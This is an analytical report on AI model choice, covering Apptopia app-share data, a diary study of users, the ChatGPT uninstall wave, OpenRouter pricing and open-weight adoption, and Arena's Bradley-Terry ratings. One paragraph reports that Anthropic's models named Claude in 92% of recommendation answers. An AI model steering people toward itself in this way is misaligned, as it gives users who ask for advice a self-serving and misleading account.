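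Gemini's share of daily users among seven chatbot apps in the United States rose from about 13% in August 2025 to 25% in February 2026, according to the March 2026 edition of *Gen AI Chatbots*, a monthly brief from Apptopia, which sells app data. Apptopia calls Google's distribution through Android and Search an advantage that could limit every rival. In April, it added that Gemini reaches Android users who never download a separate app.

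Distribution probably helps, but these figures don't show how much. Android already ran on a very large number of phones in August, so its reach alone can't explain why Gemini's share doubled by February. Google may have made Gemini more prominent on those phones, or the model may have improved. Comparing Android owners with iPhone owners wouldn't isolate the effect of distribution, because the two groups differ in other ways. A phone maker could measure it by randomly varying which assistant opens when people hold down the power button.

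Copilot's record suggests that putting an assistant in front of people isn't enough to keep them using it. Its consumer app lost 84% of its daily users in the United States between March and July, according to Apptopia's September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Microsoft then merged the app with the business version, and some of the lost users may have moved there early.

The same brief puts Meta AI ahead of Gemini, by 17.7% to 17.2%. Gemini's share was 25% in earlier figures, but those left out Meta AI. Adding an app with 17.7% of the market would by itself reduce a 25% share to about 21%, so roughly half of Gemini's apparent fall may come from the change in what Apptopia counted.

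Employers have the most direct control. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, October 2026) reported that the two companies were trying to rely less on other firms' AI. A rule against using Claude, if enforced, changes what people use at work but not what they would prefer. A Microsoft engineer ordered to move from Claude to Copilot counts as a new user in Copilot's figures, just like one who switches because they like it better.

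### Ten people keep a diary

In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons for choosing a model much closer to the moment of choice than most surveys do. The team, at KAIST in South Korea, recruited six women and four men aged 23 to 29 who regularly used at least two assistants. Six were graduate students, two were software developers, one was a wildlife photographer and one was a designer. For four days, the participants wrote a short diary entry whenever they used a model, recording which one they chose, why, what they asked and how satisfied they were. They wrote 129 entries, about 13 each, and then gave interviews of about half an hour.

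All ten participants had a main model and used others for particular tasks. Four had the same favourite for work and private life, three used their main model only for work, and three had a different main model for each. A computer science student asked a fast version of Gemini about pharmacies and car maintenance but used GPT-5.2 for work, because he found correcting a cheaper model's mistakes a bigger burden than the price of the tokens. Four participants checked important answers with a second model. One pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT to set up a debate between the two models.

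Early experiences still shaped three people's choices, an effect Pyo and colleagues call first-impression lock-in. A design student found that ChatGPT was "showing off with fancy words" while Claude was calm and clear, and she still trusted Claude for writing. This fits the higher ratings that ChatGPT gets from people who started with it. But Claude may simply write better, in which case she would still prefer it even if first impressions had no lasting effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly give people good or bad answers at the start, then give everyone the same model and see whether their opinions converge.

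Four participants had tried a model because someone they knew recommended it. Another design student followed AI researchers on LinkedIn and used their reviews as his "only standard" because he thought he could never know better than they did. The computer science student ignored social reactions and trusted only benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. He said he switched immediately when a new model scored higher.

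Pyo and colleagues list only three participants as blaming their prompts for poor results, and all three relied on experts or benchmarks to tell them which model was best. One assumed that he had given the model too little information, and added test cases until it passed rather than switching models. Another, a student who followed LinkedIn, compared himself to a bad driver who complains about a Tesla. The third was a software developer who followed expert opinion.

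With ten people, the match could be a coincidence, but it makes sense. Someone who already believes they have the best model has a reason to blame themselves when it fails. Their bad results then no longer count against the model, so they may switch only when a new ranking favors another one. If many people behave this way, an outside recommendation could keep its influence long after they have enough experience to judge for themselves.

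The diaries show how these influences can work, but not how common or strong they are. Participants explained their own choices, and nobody varied which reviews or scores they saw. Pyo and colleagues warn that young, technically skilled people probably follow benchmarks more than the public does. Four days was too short to show what happens when a company releases a major new model or raises its price.

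### What it costs to leave

Assistants can save facts about a person and use them in later conversations. Old chats also hold drafts, decisions and documents that a new assistant can't access, and people learn how to phrase requests for a particular model. Someone who switches loses some of this, even if the new model is better.

Four of Pyo's participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because it already had information about them. One, a photographer, said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds, while Claude would think he was a weirdo. He could have spent a whole day teaching Claude about himself, but found the idea "just too annoying".

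His decision may have been sensible. If teaching a new assistant takes eight hours and it then saves him ten minutes a week, he needs 48 weeks to recover the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their leading models within a few months this autumn, so a different assistant might well be better by then. If a tool for moving his saved information cut the eight hours to 30 minutes, he would recover the time in three weeks. Either way, he can't be sure the new assistant is better without trying it.

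*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching assistants becomes psychologically as well as practically harder when people have told one about their relationships or how they cope with stress. It predicts that stored memory will help leading companies keep their customers, and that the effect will be weaker where people can take their history elsewhere. These claims are theoretical. A company could test them by offering memory transfer to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half stay.

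Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Sensor Tower, 2026) reports that downloads of the Claude app jumped at the end of February, shortly after Anthropic released a feature for importing memory. The feature may have made switching easier, but too much else happened that week for the download figures to show its effect. Importing saved facts also doesn't transfer what people have learned about prompting their old model. Some people are now building that skill with Claude. The training company DataCamp, cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), reports three times as much demand for Claude courses as for ChatGPT courses among people who choose their own courses.

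Adding a second assistant is much easier than abandoning the first. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 383 people with an average age of 24 and found that 93% used two or more models. The group was young, and the Chinese assistants DeepSeek and Doubao were among the four it used most, so the survey is weak evidence about Americans.

Shi and colleagues also built a website that showed four models side by side, and 19 people used it for a week. Only the first model answered automatically, and users had to ask for the others. The users still collected 8,058 answers to 1,893 questions, more than four per question, including repeat attempts. A default seems to have little influence when users can get another model's answer with one click, without retyping the question. However, the participants knew they were testing a tool for comparing models, and those who contributed more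 data got larger gift cards.

### Leaving ChatGPT over a contract

In early 2026, many people had a reason to leave ChatGPT that had little to do with the model. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to partner with the US Department of War, or Pentagon, and OpenAI announced a deal with it. The contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). A Reddit post with the words "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump.

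On Saturday, February 28, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, according to Lee. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold that day. Over the four days to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when Claude topped Apple's US app chart. On March 2, its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

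Given the timing, the deal very likely caused the uninstalls, but it had a much smaller effect on how many people used ChatGPT. Daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but some of that may be a normal weekend drop. Compared with the previous week, the fall was 2%. Some people who deleted the app may have rarely used it, and uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

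It is harder to say how much the dispute contributed to Claude's growth over the following months. This table shows each app's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States. It combines three of Apptopia's briefs, and the January and April figures come from the May edition.

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | nearly 4% |
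| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's decline hardly sped up after January. It lost about 2.4 percentage points a month from January to April, compared with about 2.3 a month from August to January, when it fell from 57% to 45.3%. Gemini accounted for much of the earlier change. Fortune (2026) reported in early February, before the dispute peaked, that rivals were already gaining on ChatGPT in both app use and web traffic.

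Most of Claude's growth in March can't have come from a net loss of ChatGPT users. Apptopia reports that the market grew by 5% that month, so for every 100 daily users in February there were 105 in March. On that scale, ChatGPT's count fell from 42 to about 40.6, while Claude's rose from 4 to about 10.5. ChatGPT's net loss was therefore only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More people than that could have moved, since new ChatGPT users would have replaced some of those who left.

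Apptopia credits Claude's success largely to product improvements and paid app-install advertising, and less to support for Anthropic's stand. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US chart on January 28 and had climbed about 100 places by February 22, though the last 20 places usually take far more downloads than the first 100. The share of users who stopped using the app also fell, from 55% in August to 36% in February, and almost all of that drop came before the deal. These figures show that Claude was already growing, but they don't separate the effect of the product from that of the advertising.

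We can't tell from Lee's or Apptopia's figures whether the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend stayed away, because Lee's stop on March 3 and Apptopia's cover all users of each app rather than following that group. In June, Apptopia reported that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT on phones, because more people were using both. The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT also rose from its January level of 58.3%.

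Those figures don't rule out a large group of switchers. About 42% of Claude's users did not use ChatGPT in January, and Claude's daily users had since grown twelvefold. Even if that share had halved to 21%, about six times as many people would now be using Claude without ChatGPT. Some of them could have left ChatGPT in February and stayed away, while others may never have used it.

Payment records show that Claude kept its gains overall. The Next Web reports that the data firm Indagari analysed card payments by about 28 million Americans and found in June that the number paying for Claude had risen by roughly 75% since January. However, the February customers included record numbers of returning Claude users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. Some people who joined during the dispute could also have cancelled and been replaced by new customers.

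### Reviews, advertising and assistants that recommend themselves

Claude's February growth also coincided with a Super Bowl advertisement, PYMNTS notes. The advertisement, news coverage, install campaigns and product changes all came within a few weeks, so national totals can't show how many users each brought in. Anthropic could measure the effect of advertising by running ads in some cities but not in others that had been growing at the same rate.

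The effect of reviews is even harder to separate from the quality of the model. A good model gets good reviews and also wins users by being good, so a rise in users after favourable reviews doesn't show that the reviews caused it. A company could test this by giving early access to a random half of the reviewers who asked for it, then comparing how many of each half's followers tried the model. One participant in the diary study let reviewers decide for him, and some DeepSeek users say that word of mouth led them to it. These accounts give a reason to expect some effect, but they can't show how many users a typical review brings in.

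Companies let some reviewers use a model before its launch, and these reviewers often have their own tests. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. A test like this is quick, and readers can judge the drawings themselves. But it covers only a tiny part of what a model can do, and a company could train for it once it becomes famous. Reviewers who want early access again also have a reason not to offend the company.

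Some creators have a more direct interest because companies pay them to promote AI products. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for creators to disclose a connection with a company if their audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Such a connection can be a payment, a free product or early access. Readers can't tell from a disclosure whether the reviewer would have praised the model anyway. To judge that, they could look for the reviewer's tests of rival models on the same tasks.

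People can also ask an assistant which assistant to use. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that when asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Someone who asks Claude whether to switch is therefore likely to be advised to stay. A model that has learned that it is Claude may simply mention the name more readily, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic trained its models to advertise. It also doesn't show that people follow the advice.

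## What do developers and companies choose when switching is cheap?

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single API, so a developer may only need to edit one line of code to switch models. Someone who leaves ChatGPT gives up more, including saved chats and a familiar app. Habit and brand should matter less on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else. If developers there still pay several times as much for a model that scores no better on benchmarks, saved chats and default apps can't be the reason.

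OpenRouter had 8 million users in May 2026, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). But Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handled about 1% or less of paid API use of models.

OpenRouter's records leave out people who use an app such as ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Young software companies are overrepresented among its customers. OpenRouter also ranks models by tokens, so one company whose coding agent reads whole codebases can outweigh thousands of people who each want a paragraph translated. Its data are therefore useful for studying what people do when they are free to switch, but are a poor guide to any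 AI company's overall market share.

### Similar scores at an eighth of the price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matches prices and token counts from OpenRouter with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and a third at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. The paper compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run.

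To measure the price gap, they ran a regression on 152 models that predicts the logarithm of a model's price from its index score, age, developer, a few technical features and whether it is open-weight. Being open-weight lowers the log price by 2.0, so an open-weight model costs about 87% less than a closed one with the same score (exp(−2.0) ≈ 0.13). The team rounds this to 90%. Competition probably explains much of the gap, because any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and some have more than 20 hosts.

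Most developers on OpenRouter stayed with closed models in 2025, even though open-weight models cost an eighth as much. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open-weight share of tokens was "consistently below 30%", but their chart shows it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue, also studying OpenRouter, found a share between 15% and 30% from May to September. The two teams may have counted free versions differently.

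The 30% figure is now out of date. Axios reports that by late August 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open, while OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten and Anthropic had none. Chinese developers account for much of the change. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that DeepSeek's share rose from around 9% in January to nearly 20% in July. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token Usage* (Park, 2026) summarises a CNBC investigation, which found that Chinese models had at least 30% of tokens in every week from early February and peaked at 46%.

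The "US enterprise" in that headline is doubtful. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's internal records and found that over half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States.

A model can also process the most tokens but bring in much less money than others. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, developers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. Anthropic received about 62% of the spending on the ten largest model makers. Park lists a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so DeepSeek's model would need about 36 times as many input tokens to bring in the same amount. Anthropic's absence from the top ten in August shows that developers were sending most of their text to other models, but Anthropic may still have earned more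 than any model on the list.

### Quick turnover, and different models for different jobs

Developers on OpenRouter take up new models quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, according to Demirer and colleagues. The same ten handled about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them was released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

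No model led in every kind of work. Over 30 days in November and December 2025, the average index score of the models developers used was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model at the time scored above 0.7, so Demirer and colleagues' description of programmers as relying on models close to the frontier is true only by comparison with other users.

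Price differences between jobs were larger. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work, the lowest of any job. The legal price suggests that people don't always buy the best model when the stakes are high. Much of the legal work may be sorting or summarising long documents, where a cheap model is good enough.

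For role-play, price may not be the main attraction of open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens these models handled, and they think one reason is that the models often have looser content filters. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year. Someone writing violent or sexual fiction may choose a model that will write the scene over one that scores higher in mathematics.

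Developers also used falling prices to buy better models. The median model score on OpenRouter, weighted by token use, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price of input tokens stayed close to $1 per million. If developers had cared only about cost, they could have paid much less for the quality they had in January.

### What a 10% price cut does

Price elasticity measures how much demand changes when a price changes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. A host selling 100 million tokens at $1 per million would then sell about 112 million at 90 cents, and its revenue would rise from $100 to about $101. The plausible range for the estimate is about −0.7 to −1.5, so revenue could also fall slightly.

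Prices of closed models hardly ever change, so the team compared different hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many developers would leave Claude for DeepSeek if the price gap widened. Because the hosts sell nearly identical products, the modest response to price suggests that many customers either don't check prices often or care about other aspects of the service. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can choose a host automatically and takes price into account.

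Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison hides some of the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use.

In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to get around the lack of price changes by grouping each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices change as models enter and leave. He estimated that when one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product rises by about 1.3% if both are open or both are closed, and by less than 0.1% otherwise. This 15-fold difference held up when he changed his assumption about the size of the market, but his estimate of how much a product's use falls when its own price rises did not. His data end in February 2026, before most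 of this year's move to open-weight models, so users may now switch between open and closed models more readily.

### Most companies settle on one model

OpenRouter publishes little about individual customers, so Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to count the models each company used. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month. The share using several had doubled from about 25% two years earlier. Most companies that used several models still put over 90% of their tokens through one. The team concludes that companies mostly use second models to experiment.

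Azure's records probably overstate how many companies rely on one model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time and didn't yet offer Anthropic's, so a company that ran GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have counted as using one model.

Token shares can also make a second model look less important than it is. Suppose a company has settled on two models for different jobs. It runs 95 million tokens of customer emails through one that costs $0.20 per million, and 5 million tokens of contracts through another that costs $10 per million. The first model handles 95% of the tokens, but the second accounts for $50 of the $69 bill.

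The journal version of the study (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) uses only data from OpenRouter. Its abstract repeats the findings on price, turnover and different uses, but not those on elasticity or single-model companies.

In an earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (April 2025), Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code used a mix of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Azure result, because each app has many programmers who can pick their own model, and the app as a whole would show a mix even if each of them used only one. As with consumers, programmers who have several models available don't necessarily divide their work between them.

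### Upgrading without leaving

Fradkin also examined Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. Use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately. Use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's open-weight Llama models did not visibly change. The new version's tokens seem to have come mainly from the old one.

Claude's users then stayed when a cheaper model with a higher score appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out a month later at $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. It scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60.4%. Gemini's use grew quickly but remained below Claude's in the weeks that Fradkin studied. Google limited developers' use of the first, free version, which may have kept Gemini's total lower.

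Rivals may have lost more to Claude than the charts show. OpenRouter's daily traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025, so new customers may have replaced those who left. Some new customers may also have gone straight to Claude when they would otherwise have chosen GPT-4o. Fradkin notes that his method assumes nothing else important happened around the release, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

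### Early users who stay

Aubakirova and colleagues measured loyalty by following groups of users who started with a model in the same month. They counted a user as retained in a later month if the user was active in that month, even after a gap. They followed people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and people who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and about 40% in each group were using the model five months later. Groups that started later left faster.

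The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect. In their account, developers try each new model on jobs that no earlier model could do. When a model can do the job, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch.

Their measure is too loose to show that. It counts someone who sends one test request in October the same as someone who sends a million, and it counts a person who used a rival model all summer as retained once they return. Early users may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to which model solved their problem first. Fradkin's results suggest that many of the first people to use a new Claude were already using an old one. They would probably have stayed longer than newcomers even if the new model had solved no additional problems.

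The researchers also have an interest in the subject because they work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter earns more when developers want access to many models, which the paper recommends. The loyalty finding is less helpful to OpenRouter, since a developer who never switches has little need for a marketplace. It favors investors in AI companies more, because it implies that being first with a capability can bring lasting income.

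### Did companies waste $25 billion?

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate how much developers' preference for closed models costs them. For each week of summer 2025 and each closed model in use, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. If there was one, they calculated what developers would have saved by moving all their tokens to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing a replacement when several models qualified. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of about 71%.

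One of their examples is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million tokens. The open-weight Qwen 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost $0.18 and beat it by 75% to 67% on a test of graduate-level science and by 52% to 46% on a coding test. GPT-4.1 still got far more use.

To estimate savings for the whole market, Nagle and Yue multiplied the median by a market size of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gives $24.8 billion. This second step is much weaker than the first. It assumes the whole market behaves like a marketplace that accounts for about 1% of it. The market size comes from a Menlo Ventures survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, and Nagle and Yue extended that estimate to the full year by assuming exponential growth. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it benefits from a large estimate. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes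 open-source software.

The savings estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle calls a valid reason not to switch, according to MIT Sloan. It also assumes that a model with a higher score on one benchmark is at least as good for every job. Some of the savings don't depend on open-weight models. Nagle and Yue point out that many developers were using an old closed model when a newer closed one was both better and cheaper.

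The calculation shows that price and benchmark scores leave a great deal unexplained. In most versions of a separate regression, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar scores, even when they controlled for price.

### Why pay more for the same score?

Demirer and colleagues found that many developers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price. Brand, price and worries about data can't explain that choice, because both models came from the same company and cost about the same. The most obvious explanation is that the older model did some jobs better in ways that benchmarks miss, but developers may instead have wanted to avoid testing their software again.

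Small differences in quality can matter more than large differences in price when a person has to check the work. Suppose a closed model costs $2 per attempt and gets an acceptable result 90% of the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.20 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the company simply retries after a failure, the average cost of an acceptable result is:

(cost of the model + cost of checking) / success rate

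The table shows how the cheaper choice depends on the cost of checking.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
| $5 | $7.78 | $8.67 |

Two companies that NPR interviewed fit this pattern. Lindy, which makes assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek because DeepSeek was about ten times cheaper. Comment.io, which makes a document editor for programmers, stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI because its chief executive didn't want to spend weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Both choices can be right, because checking a rough draft of an email takes less time than finding a subtle bug in a new product.

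The work of integrating a new model may also affect whether developers switch. Changing the model's name takes one line, but developers also adjust their instructions to a particular model, and they need to retest them because a new one may respond differently. This could explain the Claude 4 example as well as a difference in quality could. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could pay for retesting at a random half of companies and see whether more of them switch than the other half.

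Coding apps can also steer people towards a model. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week of its release in August 2025, after xAI made deals with coding apps and made the model free for Roo Code's users. Use of the other leading models continued much as before. This shows that distribution through apps and free access can quickly add new use, but it doesn't show that integration keeps users from leaving.

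Reliability and speed are easier to test, because different hosts offer the same open-weight model with different levels of service. In the regression by Demirer and colleagues, a host that took 10% longer to start answering processed about 1.3% fewer tokens. The effect is small, but some hosts took more than five times as long to start as the fastest one, so the difference in usage between them could be much larger. The regression didn't include outages, which may matter more to a company whose product stops working when the model does.

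Rules about data probably hold back some companies, although they don't always favour closed models. Nagle and Yue heard from organisations that believed using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that the Chinese developer of a model could read what they sent to it. Neither is necessarily true, because a company can run DeepSeek's model on its own computers or pay an American host. NPR reports that many do so to keep data in the United States. Other companies worry more about sending their internal knowledge to OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios found that this concern is now one reason for choosing open models, though the people it quotes work for companies that sell such alternatives.

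The evidence that brand matters is less direct. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the commentator whoisnnamdi argues that brand matters more than intelligence, because knowing which company made a model improves predictions of its price by more than the index score does on its own. But a company's name also reflects its costs, its support and any strengths the index misses. Fradkin points out that developers tried Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Google was not yet known for frontier models. Brand may matter more inside large organisations. Nagle and Yue suggest that a manager who picks OpenAI is unlikely to be blamed if the project fails.

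The move to open-weight models in 2026 helps narrow down these explanations. Brands and fears about data rarely change much in eight months, but companies' AI bills did. American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). Lindy, which has more than two dozen employees, spent more on Anthropic's models than on payroll. A company that ignored a 90% discount on a small bill has good reason to reconsider when that bill becomes its largest expense. Open-weight models were also catching up faster, taking an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on the science test that Nagle and Yue used in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025.

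However, OpenRouter's user count roughly doubled between November 2025 and May 2026. If most of the newcomers came for cheap models, the open-weight share could have risen even if few existing customers switched. Distinguishing newcomers' choices from switching by existing customers would require records that follow the same customers over time, which OpenRouter has but doesn't publish.

### How companies pick a model

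Companies have better ways to choose than a public benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they can test models on their own work, ideally with staff grading the results without knowing which model produced them. They can then run a pilot, sending a random share of real work to the new model for a few weeks and comparing how often staff accept each model's results. This would show whether the expensive model is worth its price for that company and remove most of the influence of brand.

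The companies that explained their choices to NPR described a less formal process. Lindy's founder changed supplier after repeated meetings about costs. Comment.io's chief executive based his choice on how much time he expected to lose to mistakes, and said his company would start evaluating Chinese models once Anthropic and OpenAI stop subsidising their subscriptions. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless, a model host that sells access to the cheaper models, compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda, and said many customers are happy to be one step behind the best.

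Many companies don't have to choose a single model. Routing software sends each request to a model that suits it, such as a cheap one for sorting emails or an expensive one for a difficult bug. According to Axios, a company can set how much weight the router gives to cost, speed and performance, and which models and hosts it trusts with its data. A model the company hasn't approved gets no requests, however well it scores, and staff whose work depends on the chosen model may never know which others the company ruled out.

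Company budgets suggest that buying from several AI suppliers is common. In the data behind DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, 83.3% of AI-buying companies had Anthropic in their budgets in March 2026, and 66.7% had OpenAI. Those shares add up to 150%, so at least half the companies paid both. But every percentage that DualEntry, a business software company, gives for an individual supplier matches a whole number out of 24, which suggests a sample of about two dozen companies. Anthropic's lead would then be four companies. The budgets also don't show whether a company chose a supplier after careful tests or because one team asked for a subscription.

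Axios reports that average token costs have fallen sharply since mid-May as large American developers cut prices to win back customers. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told NPR in July that he expected these developers to respond this way and was therefore pessimistic about the Chinese models' prospects. In late August, after three months of falling prices, open models still held the top five places on OpenRouter.

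## What do Arena votes reward?

Arena voters choose between anonymous answers and pay nothing, while developers on OpenRouter know which model they are paying for. Brand, price, saved chats and default apps therefore can't influence Arena votes, unless a voter recognises a model by the way it writes. Studies of these votes find that people prefer accurate answers, especially over badly wrong ones. They also tend to prefer longer answers and slightly dislike answers that sound unsure.

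### From a vote to a rating

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Arena in 2023, and it became a company in 2025. A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it under the labels A and B. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both bad", or can keep talking to both models and vote later. Arena reveals the models' names after the vote.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people vote early. In the English-language votes, 68% of voters picked a winner, 17% called a tie and 15% rejected both answers. Voting is optional, so people with no strong view may have left without voting.

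Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating *R*. The ratings predict how often one model beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 20 points, the exponent is −0.05 and 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, so A should win 1/1.89 of the votes, or about 53%. With a 100-point lead, A should win about 64%. Only the gap between the two ratings matters, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change these percentages.

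Arena computes the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. This is fairer than counting wins, because beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one. It also lets Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of the votes between them. That prediction assumes quality can be measured on a single scale, and it will be wrong if C is good at exactly the things A does badly.

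A small lead takes many votes to establish. With 1,200 direct votes between two models, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, about as large as the advantage from a 20-point lead. Huang (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Arena. Those were the most influential votes, and removing the same share at random would rarely matter, but the result means that the top models were close to a tie.

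According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes so outsiders can check its work. The public leaderboard includes only models that anyone can use, but companies have also privately tested unreleased variants on Arena. Arena has raised $100 million from investors including a16z, and it benefits when AI companies treat its rankings as important.

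### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena, and Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, controlled for how the answers looked and found that the ranking changed. In the first version of this correction, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, controlled for length, headings, bold text and list items.

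Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *c*₁ × (difference in length) + *c*₂ × (difference in headings) + …

Each *c* measures how much a feature attracts votes and is the same for every model. The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. Suppose model A has a raw lead of 100 points over B, but A's answers are longer, and the extra length alone would win 60% of votes between otherwise equal answers. A 60% share corresponds to about 70 points, so adjusting for length reduces A's lead to about 30 points, at which A would win about 54% of votes.

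Arena later extended the correction to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and five levels of sentiment to the list of features.

The clearest figures on how ranks change come from a rival leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) ranked 13 models with and without controls for length, formatting and loading time. A model's rank there is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, so several can share a rank.

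| Model | No controls | Length only | All three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Google's two models wrote long answers and did worse once length was controlled for. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

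Neither column is simply the true ranking. If someone asks about a drug's side effects and one answer correctly lists eight while the other lists three, the longer answer should win. Style control may discount some of that advantage as an effect of style. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its control for sentiment, since cheerful answers may also be better.

Voters on Scale's board tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. They may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, or better models may simply be slower. Scale could test whether the wait itself affects votes by delaying a random half of the answers by a few seconds.

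### Features of winning answers

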